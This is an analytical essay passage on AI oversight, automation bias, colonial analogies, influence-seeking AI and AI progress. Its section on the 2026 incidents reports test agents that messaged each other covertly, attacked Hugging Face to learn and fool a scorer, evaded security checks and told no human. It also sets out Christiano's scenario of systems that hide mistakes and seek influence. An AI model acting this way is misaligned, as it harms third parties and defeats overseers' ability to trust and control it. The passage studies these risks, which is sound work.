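Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation when other available evidence contradicts it. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023. They asked 27 radiologists to grade mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. After ten practice images with correct suggestions, the radiologists graded 40 more, 12 of which had deliberately wrong suggestions.

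When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct grade about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct only 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. No patient's treatment depended on the answers, so they may well be more careful at work. Still, the evidence that contradicted the AI was on the screen, and interpreting such evidence is a radiologist's job.

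People can fail to intervene even when they are watching closely. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a Financial Times column reprinted in The Straits Times, describes an experiment at Volvo Cars in which almost 30% of people let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object. The researchers reported in 2018 that people crashed even with their eyes on the obstacle and their hands on the wheel. The car had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour, so they expected it to deal with the obstacle.

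Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply this kind of research to AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper that draws on other people's experiments and reports none of its own. They distinguish automation bias from anchoring, in which people agree more readily with a system's decision if they see it before forming their own. They also describe "approval fatigue", in which a user stops reading an agent's permission requests because there are many in a session and nearly all are harmless. The user also wants the task finished, so she is poorly placed to stop the agent from doing it badly.

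An agent gives its overseer far more to check than a single recommendation does. She has to follow its plan, the tools it picks, what it sends to each tool and what comes back, often faster than she can read. According to a study that Mitchell and colleagues cite, experienced programmers therefore take shortcuts, assuming that the agent will do what its plan says and that code is correct if it passes the tests. The EU's AI Act will require people who oversee high-risk systems to be able to interpret the output, override it and remain aware of automation bias. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules rarely address whether an overseer can realistically do this at every step.

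Mitchell and colleagues also worry about what happens when developers train a system on its users' approvals. A tired user approves a confident summary that is easy to skim, the approval counts as success in training, and the next version writes more summaries like it. This can happen without anyone intending it. The mechanism is plausible, but they do not show that it has happened in a product.

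One objection they consider is that people will adapt to agents, as people did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, whereas an agent acts and asks the user to authorise it. They add that the systems are changing faster than people can adjust. Their evidence that overseers lose their skills is still early, and some of it is self-reported. Experienced Claude Code users interrupted the agent more often, which may be a sign that people do adapt.

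### Code review at a company that doubled its output

Software companies keep detailed records of who approved what, and these records are some of the best evidence on human review outside the laboratory. Programmers propose changes to a program in a pull request, which a colleague usually reviews before the changes go in. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at one medium-sized software company, from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer told staff to double their output within twelve months by using AI.

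The average active developer submitted 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44 in April 2026. By then, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. After accounting for other changes over that period, He et al. attribute an increase of roughly 50% to the tools themselves. Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold because the company also had more developers, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

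| Share of pull requests with | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| A review with a comment that a person wrote | 39% | 21% |
| A person's approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| A review by an AI system | About 19% | About 84% |

The amount of real reviewing rose even though its share fell. For every 100 pull requests at the start, the company had about 310 at the end, so the number with a written human comment rose from 39 to roughly 65. The number that no colleague had reviewed rose from 11 to roughly 99. The typical reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, and handled the extra load by approving about twice as many as before without commenting.

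The quality measures hardly changed. The share of pull requests that the company accepted fell from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change fell slightly. Programmers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. One explanation is that human reviewers had never caught much that automated checks would miss. In that case the company lost little, but its reviewers hadn't been deciding much before AI arrived either. Half of all pull requests were already being approved without comment. Another explanation is that the damage takes longer to appear. He and colleagues had no data on outages or on how hard the code is to maintain, so they rule out only a sudden drop in quality. They also chose an unusually favourable company, with no limit on what it spent on AI tools.

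Data from other organisations are mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for those with traces of AI, but weighting the figures by contributor removes this gap, which suggests that a few prolific people cause most of it. Among the contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. The earlier figure predates the first detectable AI pull requests, so these people already worked with less supervision than their colleagues.

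*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that in open-source projects, where outside volunteers can submit changes, most pull requests that people write with AI close without any explicit review. Among these, pull requests from people with little responsibility for the code got faster approval and less scrutiny than those from core members. For work without AI, the pattern was reversed, and outsiders waited longer. A project might reasonably give an outsider's small, tidy fix little scrutiny, but outsiders are also the contributors whom reviewers know least.

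*How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of the five agents it examined drew more comments on average than those from people, although projects accepted the agents' work faster. At the company that He and colleagues studied, AI-written changes were as likely as others of the same size to get a human review once the company had set its target, and they received about 9% more human comments. Reviewers there had too much code to review from both AI and their colleagues, but they don't seem to have trusted the AI's code more.

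### Twenty seconds for a target

The most serious claim that human approval had become a formality concerns Lavender, the Israeli system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One of the intelligence officers who spoke to +972 in 2024 said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and handled dozens a day. He said he mainly checked that the person was a man before approving a strike. The officers also said the army knew from testing a sample that Lavender was wrong about one time in ten.

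This kind of check can catch only one sort of error. The officer would probably have noticed if Lavender had marked a woman, but he could not have recognised a civilian who shared a militant's name or had inherited his phone. Lack of time may not fully explain such brief reviews, since 90 targets at 20 seconds each take only half an hour. The officers described constant pressure to supply more targets, and a reviewer who rejects targets works against that demand.

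The Israeli military replied that its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it meets the definitions in international law and the army's own rules. Both accounts could be true if some officers did not follow the directives. The officers interviewed were anonymous, and the army has not published review times that would let anyone compare the two accounts.

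An organisation may have a reason to keep an approver who decides very little. In 2019, according to The Straits Times, the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish described the "moral crumple zone". The front of a car crumples to protect the passengers, and a person inside an automated system may likewise absorb the blame when the system fails. Reza Khan was in a similar position in Bengal. When the Company arrested him in 1772, the accusations included profiting from grain during the famine, although the Company had controlled the revenue and the army for seven years.

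### Reviewers who catch mistakes

Some reviewers overrule the software when they should. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gives a risk score for each report of possible child abuse or neglect to its hotline staff, who then decide whether to send an investigator. For a time, a technical fault caused the software to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared these with the scores that staff should have seen. They reported in 2020 that staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even though overriding the software required a supervisor's approval.

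These workers had their own source of information, which the officer in Gaza seems to have lacked. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records. They also had time to use this information and a supervisor who would listen to their reasons.

Aviation has worked on the same problem for decades. The Straits Times notes that after several disasters, airlines learned to teach pilots how each automatic mode works and how it can fail, and to have them fly by hand occasionally.

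Another remedy is to make people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who had to replace an ingredient in a meal to cut its carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation straight away. Others had to choose an ingredient first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it. Designs that made people think first reduced their reliance on wrong suggestions more than explanations did. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that helped most, so a company that sells such software has a reason to leave them out. Boudreaux himself lays out his own ideas before he asks a model anything.

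Mitchell and colleagues list many more measures, including compulsory breaks and reviewing finished work in blocks instead of one request at a time. They would also bar anyone who benefits from an output from approving it. The Medicare trial doesn't meet that condition, because the clinician's employer profits from refusals.

Mitchell told CBS News that technology companies want their products to be frictionless, but that some friction in the right place makes people notice what they would otherwise miss. Friction takes time, so it faces the same competitive pressure as the reviewer who cost 5 per decision.

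### How to tell whether an approval is real

Boudreaux would track how often people override AI, how much time they have to decide, and how many kinds of decision the system handles. The override rate is the easiest of these to collect, but also the easiest to misread. The table uses invented numbers for two benefits offices. In each, the software makes 10,000 recommendations a month and the clerks overrule 100 of them. The example assumes that clerks never overrule a correct recommendation.

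| | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 105 | 1,000 |
| Wrong recommendations that clerks overrule | 100 | 100 |
| Wrong recommendations that take effect | 5 | 900 |
| Share of errors caught | 95% | 10% |

Both offices report an override rate of 1%, but only office A's review works. A director can tell them apart by planting wrong recommendations in the clerks' queues. Of 100 planted in each office, the clerks should catch about 95 in office A and about 10 in office B. She can then estimate how often the software is wrong by dividing the override rate by the share caught, which gives about 1% for office A and 10% for office B. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. Airports already test screeners this way, with software that adds images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags and records whether the screener notices. A benefits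 office would have to use invented applicants, or stop each planted refusal before it reached a real applicant.

Time per decision can show that a review is empty, but not that it is sound. If a file takes six minutes to read and the clerk approves it after 40 seconds, she hasn't read it. If she takes ten minutes, she may have spent the time on something else. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking at whether reviewers take longer over complicated cases and ask for more information when the stakes rise.

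The office could also withhold the recommendation in a random sample of cases and let clerks decide these alone. If they refuse 20% of applications without the software's advice and 35% with it, the advice is changing the outcome in at least 15 cases out of every 100. This measures how much the software decides. Its influence isn't necessarily bad, since the software may be right and the clerks too lenient. Deciding some cases alone also keeps the clerks in practice.

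All these measures can go wrong once people's jobs depend on them. A clerk with a quota of overrides will overrule some good recommendations to fill it. Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledge that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could use for other purposes. Moon and Boudreaux recommend considering a minimum number of people in the decisive coalitions for areas such as war, democratic government and critical infrastructure, but without tests of attention, three people who sign everything would satisfy that rule.

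Planted errors and timers also don't address agenda control, because a reviewer can read every paper carefully and still never learn what the system left out. A committee could check for this by asking for a few of the discarded options at random and voting on them alongside the shortlist. If it regularly preferred the discarded options, the system had been making the committee's decisions by choosing the shortlist.

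## Does it matter that there may be no adversary?

A critic can say that "encroachment" is the wrong word for delegation to AI because it implies an adversary. The East India Company wanted Bengal's taxes, and its officers planned how to get them. A payroll system only calculates wages. It has no plan to take over the finance department's budget, or to gain more control when the last clerk who understood the pension rules retires. The critic can add that the word is harmful because it sends people looking for an enemy when they should be reading contracts and training staff.

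Fearon's model of territorial bargaining supports the critic, because the defender in the model loses land only when a challenger keeps demanding more. Without a challenger, a city that has delegated 30% of its cases to AI would have no reason to expect to lose the rest unless it chose to hand them over.

The objection rests on two assumptions that are each only partly true. The first is that colonial expansion depended on somebody intending to expand, and the second is that nothing comparable drives delegation to AI.

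### How much of British expansion was intended?

In 1883 the Cambridge historian John Robert Seeley wrote in *The Expansion of England* that Britain seemed to have conquered and peopled half the world "in a fit of absence of mind". He was complaining that the public was indifferent to the expansion. While it was going on, he says, the British did not let it affect their imaginations or change their ways of thinking. People often quote the phrase as a claim that nobody meant to build the empire, but officials can pursue an expansion on purpose while the public ignores it.

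Seeley also thought that the conquest of India was largely unplanned. He tested the popular theory that the Indian empire grew out of trade and found that conquest and trade had not advanced together. Trade with India was still insignificant in 1811, shortly after Wellesley's vast annexations. It rose sharply around 1830, during a peaceful interval, and grew very fast in the 25 years after the rebellion of 1857, when Britain annexed almost nothing. This is decent evidence that the governors-general were not conquering to gain markets. It doesn't show that they had no aims, because they also wanted land revenue and security against France, which the trade figures don't measure.

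Parliament had tried to forbid conquest in India. Pitt's India Act of 1784 declared that schemes of conquest there were "repugnant to the wish, the honour, and policy of this nation". It barred the governor-general from starting a war without orders from London unless an enemy had attacked, or was preparing to attack, the British or a state that the Company had promised by treaty to defend. Each subsidiary alliance widened that exception by giving the Company another border it could lawfully fight over. By 1856, the Company controlled nearly all of India, either directly or through dependent princes.

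In *The “Turbulent Frontier” as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960), the historian John S. Galbraith explained how an empire could grow against its government's wishes. Men of business increasingly dominated British policy in the first three quarters of the nineteenth century, and many of them saw the empire as an expensive relic that ought to pay its own way. Governors on the frontier had more immediate worries, such as raids, disputed successions and traders asking for protection. Annexing a troubled district could settle it, but this moved the frontier up against new neighbours, where the next governor faced the same problem. Expansion could continue this way even if nobody wanted a larger empire and each governor wanted only a quiet border.

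Some colonial governors acted first and sought approval afterwards. In September 1873 the colonial secretary, Lord Kimberley, told Andrew Clarke, the new governor of Britain's settlements on the Malay coast, to report on whether to station British officers in the Malay states. Clarke instead arranged a treaty with the chiefs of Perak and reported once they had signed it. The British government accepted the treaty, which gave Perak a British Resident whose advice the sultan had to follow on everything except Malay religion and custom. The government sometimes refused, as when it made Benjamin D'Urban, governor of the Cape Colony, give up a tract of Xhosa land he had annexed in 1835. A later governor annexed it again in 1847.

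Governors had the same trouble with their own subordinates. Galbraith mentions that the politician Richard Cobden accused a naval officer, Commodore Lambert, of bringing on a war with Burma by disobeying Lord Dalhousie's instructions. Dalhousie kept the province won in the war. Simpson (2021), in *Borders*, describes how administrators "on the spot" led a flurry of border-drawing on India's north-western and north-eastern frontiers in the 1860s and 1870s. Much of what they did contradicted their orders. India had a telegraph network from the 1850s, so slow letters can't fully explain the disobedience.

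Other historians see more purpose in London's policy. Gallagher and Robinson (1953), in *The Imperialism of Free Trade*, argue that nineteenth-century Britain expanded as much through "informal empire" as through the colonies coloured red on the map. In their view, British governments consistently wanted trade, and secured it through informal control where they could and direct rule where they had to. On this reading, London disliked annexation because it preferred cheaper control, not because it was indifferent. In the 1990s, P. J. Cain and A. G. Hopkins traced much of the expansion to the City of London's financiers and the political class close to them.

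The men in India certainly intended to take territory. In 1759 Clive wrote to William Pitt the Elder suggesting that the British state take over Bengal, which he thought would yield more than £2 million a year. Before conquering Sindh in 1843, Charles Napier wrote in his journal that Britain had no right to seize it but would do so anyway. The Company's directors disliked that war and recalled the governor-general the next year, but the Company kept Sindh. The government replaced Wellesley in 1805 because his wars cost too much, but it kept most of the territory he had won.

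Expansion therefore needed little central intent to begin. The directors in London did not decide that the Company should govern Bengal openly until August 1771, fourteen years after Plassey, and Hastings carried out the decision in 1772. But expansion did need people on the frontier who wanted something, whether a fortune, a promotion or a safe border, and a government at home that usually kept what they took. The critic is wrong if the objection is that colonisation required a mastermind, but right that the colonisers had motives in all of these cases.

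### Four kinds of intent behind delegation

Christiano's 2019 essay, *What failure looks like*, did much to shape the distinction in writing on AI between drifting out of control and losing control to something that seeks power. Christiano thought a malicious AI probably wouldn't take its creators by surprise, and he described two other ways things could go wrong.

In one scenario, machine learning makes people much better at reaching goals they can measure, but helps far less with other goals. A police force can lower the number of reported crimes by preventing crime or by discouraging people from reporting it. If it adjusts its methods by trial and error to bring the number down, it will learn to do both. Investors own more and more on paper, but their advisers manipulate them into thinking their money has changed something. For a while, people fix such problems by choosing better measures.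 Eventually the fixes become too complicated for people to work out, so they hand that job to machines as well, which also pursue something measurable. There may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, partly because people do get richer for a time.

The other route begins when developers train AI systems, trying out a huge number of candidate behaviours and keeping those that score well. A system that sought influence would score well too, because doing a job well is a good way to get more responsibility. Training might therefore keep such a system as readily as one that does what people want. Christiano worries that many different goals could lead a system to seek influence, while the intended goal is much more specific. On the other hand, training changes a system gradually, so it might settle on the right behaviour before the system is sophisticated enough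 to benefit from seeking influence. He doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking systems, but he finds it very plausible that it would do so "by default".

Influence-seeking systems would at first make themselves useful and look innocuous. They would act against people only once society depended on automation so heavily that it could not recover if many systems failed at once. Military leaders might then give an order and find that nothing happened, leaving them with authority in name only. Christiano adds that there is no clear line between a measure that has broken down completely and a system that has stopped pursuing the measure.

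Neither route depends on people who want power. The philosopher Adam Bales includes such people in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, where he distinguishes between AI systems actively seizing power, people using AI to seize power, and the world becoming too complex for people to steer. Together with Christiano's account, this suggests four cases.

| Who is after what? | What it could look like in the benefits office | Evidence so far |
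|---|---|---|
| Nobody seeks control | The council wants savings, applicants want quick answers, and four clerks are left | Delegation for such reasons is common. No one has measured how much control a whole society loses |
| Firms or governments seek profit or power through AI | The vendor keeps the records in a format that only its software can read, then raises its price | Ordinary commercial and political behaviour |
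| AI systems pursue goals nobody gave them | Software trained to reduce appeals writes refusals that discourage people from appealing | Documented, including in the 2026 incidents |
| AI systems deliberately seek control | The software hides its mistakes from the auditor so that the city will give it more decisions | Not clearly shown outside artificial tests |

Kulveit and colleagues argue mainly from the case in which nobody seeks control, while Carvalho and Stanger are more worried about the owners.

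The same office can be in several of these cases at once, or move from one to another. A vendor that never meant to trap the city may discover at renewal time that the city can't leave. On Bales's account of domination, one party has power over another if it can get the other to do things it wouldn't otherwise do, and that power is plausibly illegitimate if its holder could use it against the other's interests or without having to consider them. Some philosophers hold that such illegitimate power is domination even if its holder never uses it. On that view, the city has a problem as soon as the vendor could double the price at will, however friendly the vendor is. The company that runs a payroll system can hold this kind of power even though the system itself, having no goals, can't.

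AI systems could come to seek power even if nobody wanted them to. In the usual argument, as Bales sets it out, developers may build systems that choose actions to promote a goal, because such systems are useful. Money, technology and access help with nearly any goal, and having more of them usually helps more. A system could therefore seek power only as a means to its goal, much as Galbraith's governors took territory to get a quiet border. Bales guesses that AI will not seek power insatiably, partly because he doubts some steps of the argument and partly because he expects people to act against the risk.

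### What the 2026 incidents show about motive

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of AI agents on hacking exercises, with each agent supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents had written as they worked, and published their findings in August (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

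The developers of the exercises estimate that 30–40% of them can't be solved in the intended way. The agents had found a shortcut to the right answers, but they believed that an automatic scorer would read the record of their work and disqualify them. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had not set up any such check, and the agents could have passed by submitting their answers.

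The investigators had an AI system label the reasons that 100 agents gave for joining the attack, and an agent could have several.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials in general | 66 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The scorer was the main motive in about 60 of the 100 cases, and solutions or earlier attempts were the main motive in about 30. The investigators had no time to check these labels in detail.

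Nobody had told the agents to tamper with the scoring or attack another company. These aims grew out of their aim to pass. The agents also understood their instructions. Many wrote that the attack was outside their task, and one declined to take part because the attack was malicious, but such reservations rarely changed what the agents did. Between three and six considered alerting a person, but none did.

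However, Wijk and colleagues found little sign that the agents wanted lasting control. The agents often tried to get around automatic security checks, but they rarely wrote about hiding from people. One agent that coordinated much of the cheating hoped that Hugging Face's computers were connected to its exercise. When other agents found no connection, it seemed to lose interest, although its record ends soon afterwards. Some agents also risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others, which a system that cared only about its own survival would not do. The Company, by contrast, stayed in Bengal after it got the trading rights it had first asked for.

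This evidence can't rule out a wish for control. The investigation did not cover how the behaviour arose in training or whether the agents would have done worse in other circumstances. There was so much text that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read it, and these made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. About 5% of the attackers were instances of the same model the investigators used for this reading. What an agent writes while it works may also not fully explain why it acts.

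The 66 agents with a broader interest in infrastructure and credentials fit Bales's argument that access helps with almost any goal. In July, agents used their access to get a score on a task that lasted a few days. An agent with a year-long task would have more reason to keep that access. The July attack was also not isolated. OpenAI's agents had been setting up unauthorised message boards since at least May, and other companies' agents have done so too.

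### What the absence of an adversary changes

An adversary seeking control can plan its next step and wait for a moment of weakness. Wellesley demanded half of Awadh when its ruler was in no position to refuse. Software without aims would not plan or wait in this way. It also would not resist if the city took back the decisions it had delegated, although staff in the finance department might.

On the other hand, if control passes to AI through a trend with no adversary behind it, people have nobody to deter, bargain with or blame. In the colonial cases, governments could act against a particular person or company. Parliament tried Warren Hastings for seven years before acquitting him in 1795, and it abolished the Company's rule in India in 1858. Japan could cancel Lay's authority over its loan.

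A visible adversary also gives people a reason to prepare. Japan's leaders trained their own engineers quickly partly because they knew what foreign powers had done to China. Suppose a city pays £1 million a year for a small team that could take back the benefits office's work from an AI vendor. If the vendor would charge £5 million more once the city couldn't leave, the team is worth keeping. If the vendor would never do that, the team only protects against a breakdown. With a 10% chance each year of a breakdown that costs £6 million, that protection is worth £600,000 a year, less than the team costs, so the city lets the team go. That makes financial sense for one city, but if every city does the same, the country may run out of people who can assess a claim.

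The balance of these advantages and disadvantages depends on who, if anyone, is seeking control. Where nobody is, a single institution probably gains more than it loses. It can rehire its clerks without a fight, and people it harms still have someone to sue. Robodebt had no aims of its own, but its victims could take the Australian government to court. Across a whole economy, the lack of anyone to oppose matters more. Competition can push every firm towards the next step as steadily as Fearon's challenger would, and no firm can stop it. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process. The critic is right that "encroachment" is the wrong word here, because it requires another party to gain control, and people may lose control without anyone else gaining it. "Erosion" would be more accurate, though the loss could be just as large.

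Firms and governments that seek profit or power through AI are adversaries in the ordinary sense, and the colonial comparison fits them best. They can plan, and they can exploit a city that has lost its clerks. But a state can also tax firms, sue them, break them up or buy from their competitors. As long as it keeps its courts, revenue and police, it probably gains more from having an identifiable opponent than it loses to the firms' planning. That advantage shrinks if the firms gain enough influence over the people who would act against them.

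AI systems that pursue goals nobody gave them exploit weaknesses, as Hugging Face discovered, but people don't face an opponent that wants to stay in charge. So far, that advantage seems to outweigh the difficulty of deterring such systems. When Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents, some noticed that their credentials had stopped working and decided to wait. Developers can also change the conditions that produce the behaviour, for example by giving credit to an agent that correctly reports a task as impossible. Threatening agents with detection looks less promising, because the agents in July believed a scorer would check their work and responded by looking for ways to falsify the record.

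An AI system that deliberately sought control would be an adversary, so people would lose the advantages of not having one. The Nawabs knew they were dealing with the Company, but people might not recognize such a system as an adversary, since it would do good work and look harmless for as long as that served it. Christiano argues that people can suppress influence-seeking only while they understand the situation better than the systems do, and that once AI does most of the checking, the AI checkers face the same pressure to seek influence. The system's planning would then matter far more than anything people could gain from having someone to oppose.

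## Does the faster pace make the loss harder or easier to notice?

The East India Company annexed Awadh in 1856, ninety-one years after their first treaty. By then everyone who had negotiated the treaty was dead, and the last kings had never known an Awadh without Company troops. AI companies release new models a few months apart. The imaginary benefits office handed over its decisions in three years, under the same director.

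A fast loss of control leaves people less time to respond, but more of them will remember how things worked before, so they can tell that something has changed. Which effect is stronger depends on how fast decisions are moving to AI, and the best-known measure of AI progress doesn't show that.

### How fast are AI systems improving?

METR measures an AI system's ability as a length of time. It pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. An AI agent then attempts each task several times. Agents generally do worse on tasks that take people longer, so METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time people took. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

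METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, an OpenAI model from August 2025 with a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The horizon measures how hard the tasks an agent can do are, not how long it can work alone. When agents succeed, they are usually several times faster than people.

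*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) reported that the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR recalculated the trend with more tasks. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, according to *METR have released Time Horizons 1.1*, and its estimate for the period since 2024 was 89 days. Later estimates from Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are close to four months. The pace surprised even a METR staff member, who admitted in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts only a month old already felt much too conservative.

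The measurements are least certain for the newest models. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) uses 228 tasks, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. When a model solves nearly every task, there are too few failures to show where its limit lies, so METR warned in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out a similar shortage in 2025, when the best models had horizons of one to four hours and only 14 tasks fell in that range.

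Errors in the human times may also make the best models look better than they are. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for this could lower their horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from nothing to 60%. If the horizon doubles every four months, a 30% reduction is equivalent to only about two months of progress, and a 60% reduction to just over five months.

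A larger difficulty is that AI agents do unusually well at software. METR (2026) found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require an agent to use a screen as a person would. If that ratio still held, a model with a horizon of 16 hours in software would have a horizon of only 10 to 24 minutes on such tasks. METR's tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents do worse when the work is messier.

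The recent speed may not last either. *METR time horizons now 10x/year* predicts slower progress from 2026 or 2027. It attributes part of the recent speed to rapid growth in companies' spending on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. This spending can't keep growing so fast once it is a large share of the total.

### Can institutions respond in time?

Dario Amodei thinks politics moves far too slowly for AI, although Anthropic, the company he heads, contributes to the problem by helping to set AI's pace. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. He writes that in four years AI models have gone from barely producing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies.

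European law offers a test of his argument. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and it became law in August 2024. Its main duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that helps decide on jobs, credit or public benefits, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved that date to 2 December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products such as lifts. The technical standards that would tell companies how to comply were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the law.

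The postponement lasts 16 months. How far AI would advance in that time depends on which doubling time continues to hold.

| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in 16 months | Growth in task length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR's original trend from 2019 | 2.3 | 5 times |
| 131 days | METR's trend since 2023 | 3.7 | 13 times |
| 4 months | Approximate figure from later estimates | 4 | 16 times |
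| 89 days | METR's trend since 2024 | 5.5 | 44 times |

If the horizon doubles every four months, a model with a 16-hour horizon at the start of the delay would have a successor with a 256-hour horizon at the end, or more than six working weeks. Nobody could check this prediction with METR's current tasks.

Software's authority doesn't necessarily grow with the length of the tasks it can do. If a clerk takes 40 minutes to assess an application for housing benefit, software that can already do 40-minute tasks gains no power over the applicant when it becomes able to do tasks sixteen times as long. Robodebt did its damage with simple arithmetic. Software gains authority when an office changes its rules or its staff stop reading the files. The ability to do longer tasks makes these changes more tempting, because software that could only assess an application might become able to run the whole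 office, but somebody still has to give it that job.

The delay more directly affects what companies may do in the meantime. The postponed duties include effective human oversight. A recruitment system put on the European market before the new date can stay there without meeting these duties unless its design changes significantly. An employer therefore has 16 more months to install one and dismiss the people who read applications. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) nevertheless warns companies not to treat the delay as a general pause in regulation. Other parts of the Act already apply, as do the limits on automated decisions in European data protection law.

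Governments can also move quickly when they already have the necessary powers. At the end of March 2023, four months after ChatGPT appeared, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked access in Italy for about a month, until it had made changes. Amodei's comparison therefore fits writing new laws better than using existing ones.

### Why people miss slow change

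The argument that faster loss is easier to notice comes largely from environmental research. In his 1995 essay *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, the biologist Daniel Pauly argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against that level. By the time the next generation begins work, there are fewer fish, and the lower number becomes the new normal. Fish can therefore almost disappear without any generation seeing more than a moderate decline.

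Pauly proposed this idea and illustrated it with anecdotes. Ten years later, Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California. Compared with the youngest, the oldest named five times as many once-abundant species that were now depleted.

People's idea of normal can also shift within a few years. Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019), in *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week, they counted the posts about weather and compared the temperature with the 1981–1990 average for that place and season. They also had each county's weather records for the previous 15 years.

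People posted more about the weather when it was unusual for the place and time of year, but the effect faded with repetition. After more than five years of unusually cold weather in a row, people no longer found it worth mentioning. They seemed to get used to unusual heat even faster, though Moore and colleagues had less data on this and the estimate is less precise. People appeared to judge the weather against what they had experienced two to eight years earlier.

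People stopped mentioning extreme weather even though it still bothered them. Moore and colleagues checked this by measuring the mood of posts that didn't mention weather at all. Extreme temperatures still made these posts more negative after five to ten years.

Moore and colleagues then applied the same shifting baseline to climate projections for the rest of the century, under a scenario with very high emissions. Even as the country grew much hotter, people would find an average of 26% of years cooler than they expected. (Frogs do better than the popular story suggests, since modern biologists say that a frog in slowly heated water will jump out.)

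How people see a gradual change presented also affects whether they notice it. In *Binary climate data heightens perceived impact of climate change*, Liu, Snell and colleagues showed 799 people data about a fictional town with cold winters. Some saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, and others saw whether the town's lake had frozen each year. The researchers paired the graphs so that both had equally strong trends. On a scale from 1 to 10, people who saw the lake data rated the impact of climate change at 7.5 on average, compared with 6.6 for those who saw temperatures. The result held in a replication with 440 people and in another experiment with 301 people, where the researchers added a trend line to the temperature graph.

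A follow-up with 398 people helps explain the difference. Among those who saw the lake data, 73% thought there had been a sudden shift, compared with 56% of those who saw temperatures. The researchers had generated both kinds of data with a steady rate of change, so neither contained a sudden shift. People can easily mistake a slow trend in a temperature graph for ordinary variation between years, whereas a lake that used to freeze and now doesn't gives the impression of a sudden change.

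At the benefits office, the share of refusals that software decides can change gradually, like the temperature in the experiment, while whether a clerk read every refusal that month is a yes-or-no question, like whether the lake froze. A newspaper could report the month in which the answer first became "no". But either-or reporting could also make a harmless change look like a crisis, since people in the experiment saw a sudden change where there was none.

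### How pace affects both notice and time to respond

If people's idea of normal lags behind events by some years, they should still notice a change that is fast enough. Suppose an office hands its decisions to software at a steady pace until software makes all of them. Suppose also that people compare the present with five years ago, roughly the lag that Moore and colleagues found for weather, and object only when software's share of decisions has risen by at least 20 percentage points over that time.

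| Decisions handed over each year | Time until software makes all of them | When people notice | Time left to respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 50 years | Never | None |
| 5% | 20 years | After 4 years | 16 years |
| 10% | 10 years | After 2 years | 8 years |
| 30% | 3 years 4 months | After 8 months | 2 years 8 months |

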